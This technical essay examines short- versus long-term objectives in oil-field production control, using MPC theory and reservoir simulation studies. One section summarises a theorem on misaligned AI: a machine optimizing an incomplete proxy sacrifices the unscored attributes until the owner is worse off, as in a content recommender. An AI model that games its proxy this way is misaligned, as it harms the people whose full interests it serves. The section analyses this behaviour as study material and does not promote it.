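Designers can also impose a terminal constraint, which forces every plan to end in a chosen state. Grüne's *Economic MPC without Terminal Constraints* describes results showing that if each plan must end at the best steady state, the controller's long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of staying there. Without the constraint, the guarantee is weaker by an amount that shrinks as the planning window gets longer. This shortfall can recur at every step, so even a small one adds up. In one of Grüne's simulations, the accumulated loss is clear with a window of five steps and has almost vanished with ten.

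Terminal constraints also have drawbacks. The controller may be unable to reach the required state within the window, and the designer has to know which state to require. In a growth model with a choice of working hours, Grüne and colleagues found that MPC missed the best capital stock at every reasonable window length until they required each plan to end at that stock, which they could do because they already knew its value.

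An oil field has no useful steady state to aim for, since its stock of oil only falls. Msaad and McAllister (2026), in *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*, propose a method that doesn't need one. It starts from an existing control policy that is safe but mediocre. The controller calculates where that policy would lead from the end of its last plan, and its next plan must end near that point. Msaad and McAllister prove that the controller's total cost will exceed the existing policy's by no more than a fixed allowance, which the designer can reduce to zero by penalizing deviations heavily enough.

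The method was demonstrated on an energy management problem with changing prices. In an oil field, the existing policy might be a cautious production schedule. The controller could seek extra profit within its planning window while leaving the reservoir in nearly the same condition as the schedule would. The proof assumes the controller's model is correct, so an undetected water cone would undermine the proof's conclusion.

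Short windows can also be good enough for a resource that runs out. Nyambuu and Semmler (2014), in *Trends in the extraction of non-renewable resources*, use MPC with a short horizon to model a monopolist extracting fossil fuel, and report that it approximates longer-horizon models well. In a similar model by Grüne and colleagues, the stock falls steadily to zero, as standard theory predicts. But extraction in that model reduces the stock by exactly the amount produced and strands nothing, so the model does not test the kind of loss that coning can cause.

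### When the score leaves something out

The four-year controller can be seen as an example of a general problem, in which an optimizer pursues a proxy that covers only some of what its owner values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem that gives conditions under which this must lead to a bad outcome.

In the model, the world has $L$ attributes, and the owner's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase indefinitely. Each attribute has a minimum level. The owner gives a machine a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. The machine then changes the world step by step, moving only through feasible states, until the proxy reaches its maximum or is growing without limit.

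Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could improve its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one. This alone does not mean the owner is worse off, since the minimum may be tolerable.

The main theorem states that, for any level of utility, however low, the machine will eventually push the owner down to that level or below it if two conditions hold. First, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the world stays both feasible and at least that good for the owner. Second, some attribute omitted from the proxy has a low enough minimum. Under these conditions, the best state for the proxy always lies outside the set of states the owner would accept, because the machine can leave any acceptable state by sacrificing a little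 more of the omitted attribute. Conversely, if the first condition fails at some level of utility, a machine can fully optimize some proxy without keeping the owner below that level.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two it includes, the owner's utility rises at first, as the system makes worthwhile trade-offs, and then falls below its starting level.

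The oil example fits this model if each year's output is a separate attribute. The owner then values ten attributes, but the four-year controller's proxy includes only the first four. With only two plans available, the controller leaves the field producing 20 units a year for the last six years. It would give up all 120 of those units if doing so added one unit in year four. A ten-year controller with a high discount rate still gives every year some weight, so its proxy omits no attributes. The theorem therefore applies to a horizon that is too short, but not to discounting itself.

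A reservoir departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. Later output can't fall below zero, so a minimum low enough for the main theorem may not exist, and "arbitrarily bad" is the wrong description of a ruined oil field. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimizes to the end, whereas the limited capacity of wells and pipelines may stop a controller before it does much harm. In a reservoir where the extraction rate doesn't affect total recovery, a proxy that omits recovery is harmless.

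Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. One is to require the machine to keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the owner. An oil producer can't keep the reservoir constant, because every barrel extracted changes it, but a limit on how far the water may rise serves a similar purpose.

The other remedy is for the owner to update the proxy regularly so that it contains the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to respond. The owner in the model can also see the whole state of the world at every update. An oil company usually can't see the water front, and by the time water reaches the well, it may be too late to repair the damage cheaply.

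### When a shorter horizon does better

However, Jiang and colleagues show that when a controller has learned its model from limited data, planning less far ahead than its owner does can give better results even by the owner's long-term standard. They judge results using the owner's discount factor, but vary the factor the controller uses for planning. The owner's factor is best for planning if the model is perfect, but a lower one can work better if it is not.

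A longer planning horizon raises the risk of overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A very short-sighted controller takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors in its forecasts can't affect its choice. As the horizon grows, more policies (rules that assign an action to each situation) could be best under some forecast, so the controller has more ways to pick one that is good only in its model.

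Jiang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting loss. In terms of the effective horizon $H$ that the controller uses and the owner's horizon $H_{own}$, it is

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;R_{max}\left[(H_{own}-H)+2H^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_H|}{\delta}}\;\right]$$

Here $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $n$ is the number of times the controller has observed the result of each action in each situation. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $|\Pi_H|$ is the number of policies that could be best at horizon $H$. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $H_{own}-H$ accounts for the loss from planning less far ahead than the owner does. The other term accounts for the loss from errors in the controller's model, and it grows with the square of the horizon. Even if the number of possible policies stayed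 the same, doubling the horizon would take sixteen times as much data to keep that term from growing.

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. The owner's discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. A program learned each problem using between 5 and 50 short runs, then planned with various discount factors. On average, the best factor was well below 0.99 for every number of runs tested, and it rose as the number of runs increased. They found the same pattern in a search program that had an accurate model but could try only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of futures tried.

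A production engineer has reason to distrust a twenty-year forecast. In the two-plan example, the case for waiting depends on the prediction that the fast plan's output will drop to 20 units a year. If it dropped only to 60, the plans would tie without discounting, and above 60 the fast plan would recover more oil. A ten-year controller whose model exaggerated the water problem would then hold back production unnecessarily, while the four-year controller would make the better choice even though it ignores output after year four.

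But the random problems have little in common with an oil field. In those problems, each action leads at random to one of five situations, so the effects of a single decision probably fade within a few steps. In a reservoir, the main damage from a decision may appear years later and last until the field closes. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit the harm from short planning when the model is accurate, but this protection doesn't extend to problems without those features.

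The theory of Jiang and colleagues covers random errors from small samples, which more data would reduce. A reservoir model that omits coning has a systematic error instead, and it will favour the fast plan no matter how much pre-breakthrough data engineers give it. Shortening the horizon can't correct that error, because it removes the years in which the damage occurs.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning horizon by cross-validation, in which the program plans with one part of the data and checks the result on the rest. In their random problems, this came close to the best fixed horizon at each amount of data. An oil company could do something similar with records from older fields, but not with the early records of a new field, where no water has arrived yet. A controller can also combine a short window with a terminal value from a rough long-term model, as the four-year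 controller did with any value between 0.5 and 1. It then needs detailed forecasts only for the near future, and the long-term model need only be accurate enough to rank the plans correctly. NTNU's *Optimization across time-scales in oil- and gas production*, a doctoral project, is developing MPC methods for conflicts between current output and overall recovery. Some AI researchers, by contrast, deliberately train systems with short horizons as a safety measure.

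## Simulations of whether faster production lowers total recovery

A well that produces too fast draws in water early, but it may still recover as much oil in the end. A rate limit meant to conserve oil is therefore justified only if raising the production rate lowers ultimate recovery. Engineers test this on simulated reservoirs because they can deplete the same one both slowly and quickly, which is impossible with a real reservoir.

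By the early 1970s, high demand had sharply raised oil production in Alberta, and in January 1974 staff of the province's regulator made a submission on maximum rate limits. In *A Study of the Sensitivity of Oil Recovery to Production Rate*, Beveridge, Coats and colleagues (1974) simulated wells in five of the province's oil pools. They counted a reservoir as rate-sensitive only if faster production lowered the amount of oil an operator could recover economically.

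### Which recovery mechanisms need time

Beveridge and colleagues list four mechanisms that get oil out of rock, and two of them do not become more effective with extra time. One is fluid expansion, in which the oil swells as the pressure drops and pushes itself towards the well. The other is displacement, in which water or gas moves through the rock and drives the oil ahead of it. In a thin, flat layer, the oil produced depends only on how much water has passed through, so flooding it with water twice as fast yields the same oil in half the time.

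The main physical argument for producing slowly is that gravity drainage and imbibition take time, and an operator who hurries might close the well before either has finished. In gravity drainage, oil left behind by a rising water front floats up through the water because it is lighter. In imbibition, rock soaks up water by capillary force, and the water displaces oil. Imbibition can recover oil from less permeable layers after the water has run past them through more permeable ones.

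The argument matters only if these processes are slow compared with the life of the field. Beveridge and colleagues simulated a ten-foot column of rock standing in water, with properties typical of the Belly River pool. Imbibition recovered nearly all the oil it could in two days at a permeability of about 200 millidarcies, and in 800 days at 0.2 millidarcies. They estimate that imbibition would finish within 70 days in most rock of commercial interest with similar properties, which is a small fraction of a waterflood that lasts for decades.

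### Five Alberta pools

For four of the pools, Beveridge and colleagues simulated a single well and the rock around it. For Belly River, they simulated a slice of rock between an injection well and a producing well, and later a repeating pattern of wells. In each run the well produced a fixed volume of liquid a day, and incoming water kept up the pressure. As the share of water rose, the oil rate fell, until the run reached a cut-off. The main runs gave these results:

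| Pool | Liquid rates, barrels a day | Share of oil recovered, per cent | What ended the runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swan Hills, waterflood | 392; 1,570; 3,920 | 52.0; 52.8; 52.9 | Oil rate of 5 barrels a day |
| Rainbow, tight reef over water | 80; 800 | 19.8; 34.4 | Time limit of 164 years |
| Countess, thin layer of heavy oil over water | 50; 200; 500; 1,000 | 26; 42; 45; 45 | Time limit of 82 years for the two slower runs, 100 barrels of water per barrel of oil for the others |
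| Simonette, permeable reef over water | 3,000; 15,000 | 63.5; 64.2 | Oil rate of 25 barrels a day |
| Belly River, thin layered sand, waterflood | 100; 200; 400 | 44.6; 50.5; 53 | Time limit of 164 years for the two slower runs, oil rate of 5 barrels a day for the fastest |

A higher rate did not reduce recovery in any of the pools. Beveridge and colleagues then changed the simulated rock and fluid properties to test whether this result held. When they made the oil at Countess more than 13 times as viscous, recovery after 82 years was 15 per cent at 100 barrels a day and 30 per cent at 300. At Simonette they added barriers to vertical flow, cut the permeability to a fifth and shuffled the permeabilities at random, and the faster well still had a recovery 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points higher. At Swan Hills they let the pressure near the well drop until gas came out of the oil, which did no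 lasting harm.

Removing capillary pressure from the Belly River model eliminated imbibition. Recovery fell by about 10 percentage points at the slowest rate and about 4 at the fastest. Imbibition had therefore helped the slow flood more, which is consistent with the argument for slow production, but not enough for the slow flood to recover more oil than the fast one.

They also designed a hypothetical reservoir to favour slow production. It had 24 feet of tight rock, from which oil could escape only by imbibition, above six feet of very permeable rock. They made the water viscous enough to sweep the permeable layer almost clean, so that late production would depend on imbibition. Even in this reservoir, halving the production rate did not increase recovery. At 200 barrels a day, recovery was 36.8 per cent after 158 years, and at 100 barrels a day it was 36.6 per cent after 164 years.

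### How the cut-off affects the result

These results depend heavily on what ended each run. After 164 years, the slow Rainbow well was still producing 36 barrels of oil a day, with only about 1.5 barrels of water per barrel of oil, so its 19.8 per cent is the recovery so far, not the ultimate recovery. The slowest Countess well was also far from finished when the run reached its time limit.

Seven Countess runs, at rates from 200 to 1,000 barrels a day, did reach the limit of 100 barrels of water per barrel of oil, and all seven recovered 45 per cent. Faster production therefore neither raised nor lowered ultimate recovery in these runs, even though the oil layer is thin and wells there cone easily. The time limits have some justification, since no company plans to run a well for 164 years, and oil still underground by then would be of little use to the people who delayed producing it.

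A cut-off based on the oil rate also favours the fast well, because that well flushes the rock much more thoroughly before reaching the cut-off. When the slow Swan Hills well was down to 5 barrels of oil a day, it was producing 98 barrels of water for each barrel of oil. The fastest well was producing 1,045 at the same oil rate. At the prices in van Essen and colleagues' waterflood example, handling that water would cost about 15 times what the oil earned at the slow well and nearly 160 times at the fastest one, so both operators would have closed their wells much earlier.

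Beveridge and colleagues reply that fixed costs usually outweigh the cost of lifting and injecting water, so operators tend to abandon wells because the oil rate is too low. That assumption is reasonable where water is cheap to handle. At Simonette, however, the faster well produced more water per barrel of oil at every stage of depletion. If both wells had to stop producing at the same water-oil ratio, the faster one would stop sooner and leave more oil behind. Beveridge and colleagues accept that recovery there would depend on the production rate if the operator could not handle any water.

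They explain their results by adding up the oil from each mechanism. On any given date, imbibition and gravity drainage have released about the same amount of oil at either rate, while displacement has produced more at the higher rate. The faster well is therefore always ahead. But this compares the wells on the same date, and they may close on different dates. If a fast well reached its economic limit after 20 years and a slow one after 80, imbibition would have four times as long to release oil around the slow well.

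### Reservoirs that lose pressure

All five pools had water to keep up the pressure. In *Primary recovery factor as a function of production rate*, Raza, Gholami and colleagues simulated reservoirs that depend on their natural energy. They compared rates of 5,000 and 30,000 barrels a day for the oil reservoirs, and 5 million and 30 million cubic feet a day for the gas reservoirs.

| Source of energy | Recovery at the lower rate, per cent | Recovery at the higher rate, per cent |
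| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil: gas dissolved in the oil | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Oil: gas cap | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Oil: weak aquifer | 45 | 27 |
| Oil: strong aquifer | 68 | 61 |
| Oil: gas cap and aquifer | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Gas: no aquifer | 84 | 84 |
| Gas: weak aquifer | 79.6 | 86.3 |
| Gas: strong aquifer | 67 | 74 |

The oil reservoir with a weak aquifer lost 18 points of recovery at the faster rate. The aquifer seems not to have supplied water quickly enough. The reservoir produced for about 52 years at the slow rate and about six at the fast rate, so much less water had time to flow in and push oil out. This explanation is more likely than the one Raza and colleagues give, which is how easily oil flows compared with water, because that property was the same at both rates. An operator can make up for a weak aquifer by injecting water, as Beveridge and colleagues assumed.

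Raza and colleagues' program treats each reservoir as a single tank with one pressure. It can show the effect of a slow aquifer, but it cannot represent a water cone or the separation of gas from oil. This matters for reservoirs driven by dissolved gas, where the tank model shows almost no effect of rate. Morse and Whiting (1970), in *A Numerical Model Study of Gravitational Effects and Production Rate*, divided a 25-foot layer of this kind into four levels. Recovery rose from 13.5 per cent at their slowest rate to 20.9 per cent at their fastest, which was 500 times higher. At low rates, gas had time to rise to the top of the layer and flow easily to the well without pushing much oil ahead of it, which wasted the reservoir's energy.

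### Gas trapped behind water

In a gas reservoir, by contrast, encroaching water surrounds pockets of gas and cuts them off. In *The Importance of Water Influx in Gas Reservoirs*, Agarwal, Al-Hussainy and Ramey (1965) recommend assuming, without laboratory measurements, that about half the original gas saturation stays trapped. They calculate that total recovery could be as low as 45 per cent.

The amount of gas in a pocket depends on the pressure when the water closes it off. The simulations in *Calculation of Gas Recovery Upon Ultimate Depletion of Aquifer Storage*, by Knapp, Henderson and colleagues, use data in which a given space holds nearly six times as much gas at 1,000 psi as at 200 psi. An operator who produces quickly can lower the pressure before much water arrives, so each trapped pocket holds less gas. Slow production gives the aquifer time to keep the pressure up, which helps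 in an oil field but leaves more gas behind in a gas field.

Several simulations support this reasoning. In Raza and colleagues' table, faster production raised recovery from the two gas reservoirs with aquifers by about 7 percentage points, though their text gives the last figure as 71 per cent, not the table's 74. *The Effects of Production Rates and Some Reservoir Parameters on Recovery* reports that, with a strong aquifer, recovery rose from 66.6 to 91.8 per cent as the production rate increased a hundredfold, while the life of the field fell from 444 years to 23.

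The size of the aquifer matters too. *The Effect of Gas Production Rate on the Performance* (Al-Hashim, 1979) calculated that an aquifer has a negligible effect if its radius is no more than twice that of the gas reservoir. *Producing partial waterdrive gas reservoir at high rate maximizes profitability* (Westphal and McMullan, 2001) fitted a model to a Gulf of Mexico well that had recovered nearly 70 per cent of the gas in nine months. In the simulations, changing the rate between 10 and 50 million cubic feet a day made no difference to recovery. Westphal worked for the operator, which had run the well as fast as it could, but the model reproduced the well's pressure and water record.

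Knapp and colleagues found that doubling the production rate in a simulated gas reservoir could raise or lower total recovery, depending on the strength of the aquifer. They stopped each run when the well produced too much water or its pressure fell below 200 psi. With a strong aquifer, the faster rate raised recovery from 38.9 to 42.9 per cent. With a weak one, little water came in, so the pressure limit ended the run, and recovery fell from 75.7 to 69.6 per cent. Producing gas faster requires a lower pressure in the well, so the faster well reached that limit with more gas still in the rock. An operator with a weak aquifer might recover some of the difference by slowing production near the end.

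Uneven rock can also cancel the advantage of fast production, which can't lower the pressure ahead of the water if the water has a quicker route to the well. Al-Hashim cites simulations by Givens in which high rates were not necessarily best for gas lying above water. In *Study on water invasion law and development strategy of fractured gas reservoir*, Wang, Tian and colleagues modelled a deep gas field in China's Tarim Basin where water runs ahead along fractures, then soaks into the tight rock on either side and seals off the gas inside. They recommend keeping the drawdown below 5 megapascals, about 725 psi, and draining water early at the edge of the field.

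### Gas caps and fractured rock

In an oil field with a gas cap, the rate of gas production can matter as much as the rate of oil production. Core Laboratories' *Gas Supply Study, Sadlerochit Reservoir, Prudhoe Bay Field* (1976) compared 21 operating plans for the Alaskan field before its main production began. Reinjecting all the available gas while maintaining the pressure gave the highest oil recovery, about 43 per cent. Selling 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day gave the lowest, 30.5 per cent, even with pressure maintenance, a difference of 2.4 billion barrels.

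The client was a pipeline company interested in the gas supply, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against selling gas. A controller scored on this year's sales would tend to sell both oil and gas. But the engineers counted gas only until oil production ended, after which the operator could still sell the gas it had held back.

One likely reason for the loss is that oil moves up into rock the gas has left, and some of it stays there. *Importance of reservoir simulation and early reservoir management for successful field development* (2022) describes a reservoir with a recovery factor below 10 per cent despite good rock. Engineers fitted a simulation to 47 years of records and found that both the gas-oil and oil-water boundaries had risen considerably. They blamed heavy production of free gas and coning at almost all the wells. The study supports the idea that careless production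 can lose oil, but it does not separate the effect of the production rate from the effect of well design.

Faster production most clearly loses oil in fractured rock. *Oil Production from Fractured Reservoirs by Water Displacement* (Kleppe and Morse, 1974) reports simulations of a block of rock 50 feet high and wide, surrounded by narrow fractures. Imbibition is much slower here than between the thin layers at Belly River. The paper cites experiments in which imbibition time grew with the square of the distance between fractures. By that rule, rock that takes 70 days with fractures 10 feet apart would take nearly five years with fractures 50 feet apart.

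They measured production rates against the rate at which the difference in weight between water and oil would drive oil through the block. At a twentieth of that rate, water rose evenly and about 63 per cent of the oil came out before any water reached the well. At five times that rate, water ran through the fractures around the block and reached the well almost at once. With fractures that could carry ten times as much flow as the rock itself, recovery depended on both the rate and the cut-off:

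| Production rate, as a multiple of the gravity-driven rate | Recovery at 20 barrels of water per barrel of oil, per cent | Recovery at 100 barrels of water per barrel of oil, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 68.5 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 67 |
| 5 | 42 | 61 |

When the fractures carried only a tenth as much flow as the rock, the differences nearly disappeared. Kleppe and Morse also tested their model against laboratory experiments on a sandstone core inside a slightly wider tube. The model matched the measured oil production well at two injection rates.

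The oil that the fast flood left behind was still recoverable. In one run, Kleppe and Morse produced at the highest rate until the well made 30 barrels of water per barrel of oil, then cut the rate to a tenth. The water-oil ratio dropped almost immediately to what it would have been if the well had produced slowly from the start, and stayed on that path until the end. A water cone, by contrast, can stay in the well after the operator reduces the rate. An operator could therefore take the early oil quickly and slow down later, but would have to handle more water.

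Reactive control closes each well when it becomes unprofitable. At van Essen and colleagues' prices, including the cost of injection, that happens at about 4.8 barrels of water per barrel of oil. Kleppe and Morse's fastest well passed that ratio after producing almost no oil. A reactive controller would therefore leave nearly all the block's oil in the ground, although the same well would have been profitable at a lower rate.

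A company therefore can't tell from geology alone whether a reservoir is rate-sensitive. In Kleppe and Morse's block, going from the slowest to the fastest rate lowers recovery by 11 percentage points if the operator can handle 100 barrels of water per barrel of oil, and by 26.5 points if the limit is 20. A rise in the price of water disposal could therefore make a previously harmless production rate wasteful. Slowing production in every field as a precaution isn't safe, because it would trap more gas in many fields with strong aquifers. Before setting a controller's rate limits, engineers need to simulate each field up to the point where its operator would close the wells, and check whether a lower rate would keep them open longer.

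## Simulations of short-term and long-term objectives in the same oil field

An operator with a dozen wells can vary more than the speed of production. They can inject water on one side of the field this year and on the other side next year. Many schedules eventually recover about the same amount of oil, but some earn money much sooner than others, so part of the conflict between quick income and total income may be avoidable. Engineers can measure how much by optimizing a simulated field for each goal in turn.

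### The cost of hurrying in one simulated field

In 2009, van Essen and colleagues tested short-term and long-term objectives on a simulated reservoir 480 metres square and 28 metres thick, with eight wells that inject water and four that produce. Injected water reaches the producing wells more quickly through buried river channels of more permeable rock. The producing wells stay at a constant pressure, and the controller sets only the injection rates, from zero to 79.5 cubic metres a day per well. It chooses one rate for each injection well in each of four 900-day periods, so a plan for the full 3,600 days consists of 32 rates.

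The first objective was undiscounted NPV, which is the field's total cash flow. The best plan the program found was worth $47.6 million. The second objective represented the wish for quick production by discounting cash flow at 25 per cent a year, so a dollar earned on the last day counted for about 11 cents.

Van Essen and colleagues started from the best long-term plan and adjusted it in two runs to raise short-term value. The first run had no constraint on long-term value. Short-term value rose by 28.2 per cent, and long-term value fell by 5.0 per cent, or about 2.4 million dollars. The second run allowed only changes that left long-term value almost the same. Short-term value again rose by 28.2 per cent, but long-term value fell by just 0.3 per cent, or about 140,000 dollars, so nearly all of the long-term loss in the first run was unnecessary.

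The careful plan injects much more water than the original plan at the start of the field's life and less at the end. The careful and careless plans earn money equally fast at first, but the careless plan's total earnings peak and then fall before the end, because water costs more than the oil brings in. At a discount rate of 25 per cent, those late losses barely reduce the plan's discounted value.

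The 5.0 per cent may overstate the damage, because a real operator would close the wells rather than run them at a loss. The program could not choose a closing date and could only cut injection for 900 days at a time.

*Joint Optimization of Economic Project Life and Well Controls* (Shirangi, Volkov and Durlofsky, 2018) lets the program choose the closing date as well as the well pressures. An outer loop tries different project lives, and for each one an inner loop finds the best well pressures over time. The program maximizes NPV subject to a minimum rate of return, calculated assuming that the company reinvests the income at a preset rate. If the best life is shorter than the lease, the company can use the remaining years for new wells or another project that meets the same minimum, and one of the paper's examples shows the advantage of doing so. Optimizing the project life removes the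 arbitrary cut-off, but the minimum return could still favour quick projects with small reserves, as Rose and Thompson warn.

### Why many plans have nearly the same long-term value

The careful run is an example of hierarchical optimization, in which a program improves a second objective only as far as the first stays within a small tolerance of its best value. In symbols,

$$\max_{u}\;J_2(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_1^{*}-J_1(u)\le\varepsilon$$

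Here $u$ is the plan, $J_1$ is its long-term value, $J_1^{*}$ is the highest long-term value the program has found, $J_2$ is the short-term value and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The plan must also stay within each well's rate limits. The rule is useful only if many plans have almost the same long-term value. Otherwise, even a small change to the best plan would lower the long-term value by the full tolerance.

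A small example shows how so many plans can tie. Suppose a controller injects $x$ units of water early and $y$ units late. The long-term value depends only on the total and equals $100-(x+y-10)^2$, while the short-term value is $x+0.5y$. The controller starts at $x=y=5$, one of many plans with the highest long-term value, 100. To raise the short-term value as steeply as possible, it would increase both amounts, for example to 6 and 5.5. This raises the short-term value by 1.25, but the total is now too high, so the long-term value drops to 97.75. Moving 2.5 units from late to early gives the same short-term gain and leaves the long-term value at 100. The long-term value is flat in this direction because the total stays the same.

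With 32 numbers instead of two, the flat directions are harder to spot. The program of van Essen and colleagues finds and uses them in five steps:

1. It searches for the plan with the highest long-term value. At that plan, no small change improves the value.
2. It changes each of the 32 numbers slightly, reruns the simulator and records how the slope of the long-term value changes. This takes 33 runs and gives an estimate of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the value curves in every direction.
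3. It splits the Hessian into 32 independent directions and keeps those whose curvature is less than 2 per cent of the largest. Along these, the long-term value is nearly flat.
4. It calculates which change would raise the short-term value fastest, and discards any part of that change that does not lie along the flat directions.
5. It takes a small step in the direction that remains, then goes back to the second step.

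If the columns of a matrix $B$ are the flat directions, each with a length of one, the fourth step is

$$d=BB^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla J_2$$

where $\nabla J_2$ is the direction of fastest short-term improvement and $d$ is the direction the program takes. The steps have to be small, because a direction that is flat near one plan may curve farther away. Van Essen and colleagues stopped after 210 rounds for lack of time.

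Jansen and colleagues had already noticed that very different waterflooding plans can have nearly the same NPV, and concluded that the problem has many more control variables than necessary. There are probably two physical reasons. In a thin, flat layer, injecting the same water earlier produces the same oil earlier. Two injection wells may also push oil from the same area towards the same producing well, so one can replace the other.

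The results also depend on the choice of objectives. Without discounting, the date of a sale doesn't affect long-term value, so bringing production forward reduces that value only if it also loses oil or brings in more water. An owner who discounted at 10 per cent would already have a plan that earned money earlier, and would probably gain less from adding a second objective. The short-term objective also gives late income a little weight, whereas the daily or quarterly targets that many field managers face give it none.

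### The same test on a second reservoir

Fonseca, Leeuwenburgh and colleagues (2014), in *Ensemble-based hierarchical multi-objective production optimization of smart wells*, repeated the experiment on a larger and quite different reservoir. It has one injection well in the centre and four producing wells at the edges. Each well has a separate underground valve in each of five rock layers. The program sets all 25 valves once a year for 15 years, so a plan consists of 375 valve settings.

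Estimating the Hessian for 375 numbers by the earlier method would take far more simulation, so Fonseca and colleagues built up an estimate during the search for the best long-term plan. They found 187 nearly flat directions. They also tried a simpler method that does not need the Hessian. In this method, the program takes steps to improve the short-term value while the long-term value is within 0.3 per cent of its best, and otherwise takes steps to restore the long-term value.

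| How the program improved the short-term value | Short-term gain, per cent | Long-term loss, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving along the flat directions | 14.2 | 0.52 |
| Switching between the two objectives | 14.2 | 0.21 |
| Ignoring the long-term objective | 14.2 | 1.65 |

Fonseca and colleagues made the gains equal by stopping the run that ignored the long term once it had matched the others, so 1.65 per cent is not the full cost of maximizing short-term value. After 500 days, the plan from the switching method had earned about 1.5 billion dollars, compared with about 1.0 billion for the best long-term plan.

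They also simulated reactive control, which closed each well once it produced 83 per cent water. It earned money fastest but finished with a much lower total than the optimized plans. In the early years, it even did better than the optimizer that adjusted 375 numbers to raise only the short-term value. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that this optimizer had stopped too soon or was heading for a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves although better plans exist.

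In both experiments, the program optimized the plan using the same reservoir model that engineers then used to judge it. The program therefore had exact information about where the permeable rock was and how the water would move.

### When the rock is uncertain

Siraj, Van den Hof and Jansen (2017), in *Handling Geological and Economic Uncertainties in Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Objectives*, dropped that assumption. They used 100 versions of a reservoir like the one van Essen and colleagues had studied, with the same prices, number of wells and 3,600-day life. The rock differed from version to version. The program searched for the single injection schedule that maximized the average undiscounted NPV across all 100. It then improved the short-term objective with a tolerance of 0.3 per cent.

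| Strategy | Average earnings by day 720, million dollars | Average earnings by day 3,600, million dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best long-term average | 9.9 | 45.3 |
| Hierarchical optimization | 21.7 | 45.3 |
| Reactive control | 36.1 | 38.6 |

Hierarchical optimization more than doubled earnings in the first two years with almost no loss of long-term value. So even when long-term value was averaged over different models of the rock, the controls could still be changed in some directions with little effect on it. In a related run with 160 control settings, Siraj and colleagues counted 121 such directions.

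Reactive control earned 36.1 million dollars in the first two years and 2.5 million in the next eight. Its final total was 14.7 per cent below the best long-term average. In another set of runs, where the settings could change every 180 days instead of every 360, the shortfall was 6.3 per cent. Part of the larger loss may therefore come from reacting late to water rather than from producing fast.

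Whether reactive control is a mistake depends on the discount rate, which is zero in the table. If income arrives evenly within each of the two periods, reactive control and the best long-term plan are worth the same at a discount rate of about 5 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, reactive control is worth about 34.4 million dollars, the hierarchical plan 33.5 million and the long-term plan 29.6 million. A company that discounts at 10 per cent would then be right to prefer reactive control to the other two, though it could probably do better with a plan optimized for its own discount rate.

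### Early income as a way to reduce risk

Maximizing an average does not protect a company from bad luck. Two schedules can have the same average NPV over 100 versions of the rock while one of them does very badly in some versions. Siraj and colleagues therefore tried an objective that investors use for choosing shares:

$$J_{MV}=\text{average NPV}-\gamma\times\text{variance of NPV}$$

The variance measures how widely the results spread around their average, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily the program penalizes that spread. The formula uses undiscounted NPV and gives no extra weight to early income.

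The program still brought income forward. With the strongest of three penalties, average earnings by day 720 rose from 9.2 to 16.9 million dollars, while average final earnings fell by just under 4 per cent. The hierarchical method increased early income more and reduced final earnings less, but it did not narrow the range of possible results.

The effect was larger when the oil price was uncertain. For these runs, Siraj and colleagues used one version of the rock and ten price scenarios, in which the average price tends to rise over time:

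| Strategy | Average earnings by day 720, million dollars | Average earnings by day 3,600, million dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best long-term average | 26.9 | 196 |
| Hierarchical optimization | 35.2 | 195 |
| Weakest variance penalty | 67.6 | 190 |
| Strongest variance penalty | 112 | 181 |
| Reactive control | 152 | 161 |

Because prices tend to rise, the best long-term plan shifts production towards the end of the field's life. Producing oil earlier means selling it for less, so the hierarchical method could raise early income by only 31 per cent within its tolerance. Siraj and colleagues had expected a larger increase, and caution that different price scenarios might give a different result.

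The variance penalty probably favours early production here because the price scenarios spread apart over time. The oil price is fairly predictable in the first year but very uncertain by the ninth. A company with a long horizon and no discounting may therefore produce early because it dislikes risk, and an outsider who saw only the production figures could mistake its caution for short-sightedness.

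Reactive control, however, favors early income more than caution requires. The strongest variance penalty lowers the final average by 15 million dollars but brings in 85 million more by day 720. Switching from that penalty to reactive control brings in another 40 million early but lowers the final average by another 20 million.

### Following a long-term plan with a short-term controller

A schedule that is best for one model of the rock may work poorly in the real reservoir. Siraj and colleagues optimized a separate schedule for each of their 100 versions of the model, then tested each schedule on all the other versions. None did as well on average as the single schedule chosen for the whole set. However, that single schedule does not adjust to what the operator learns once production starts.

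An operator could instead replan over a short moving time window. Van Essen and colleagues doubted that this alone would drain a reservoir effectively, because the effects of a decision take so long to appear and a reservoir can be drained only once.

*A two-level strategy to realize life-cycle production optimization in an operational setting* (2013) combines the two approaches. At the upper level, a program uses a full physical model of the reservoir to calculate the best injection and production rates for the field's whole life. At the lower level, a controller with a short window adjusts the wells to keep actual rates close to the plan. It predicts the next few responses with a simple model fitted to recent measurements. The controller doesn't need to calculate the long-term effects of holding back a certain well, because its targets already account for them, much as a terminal value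 would.

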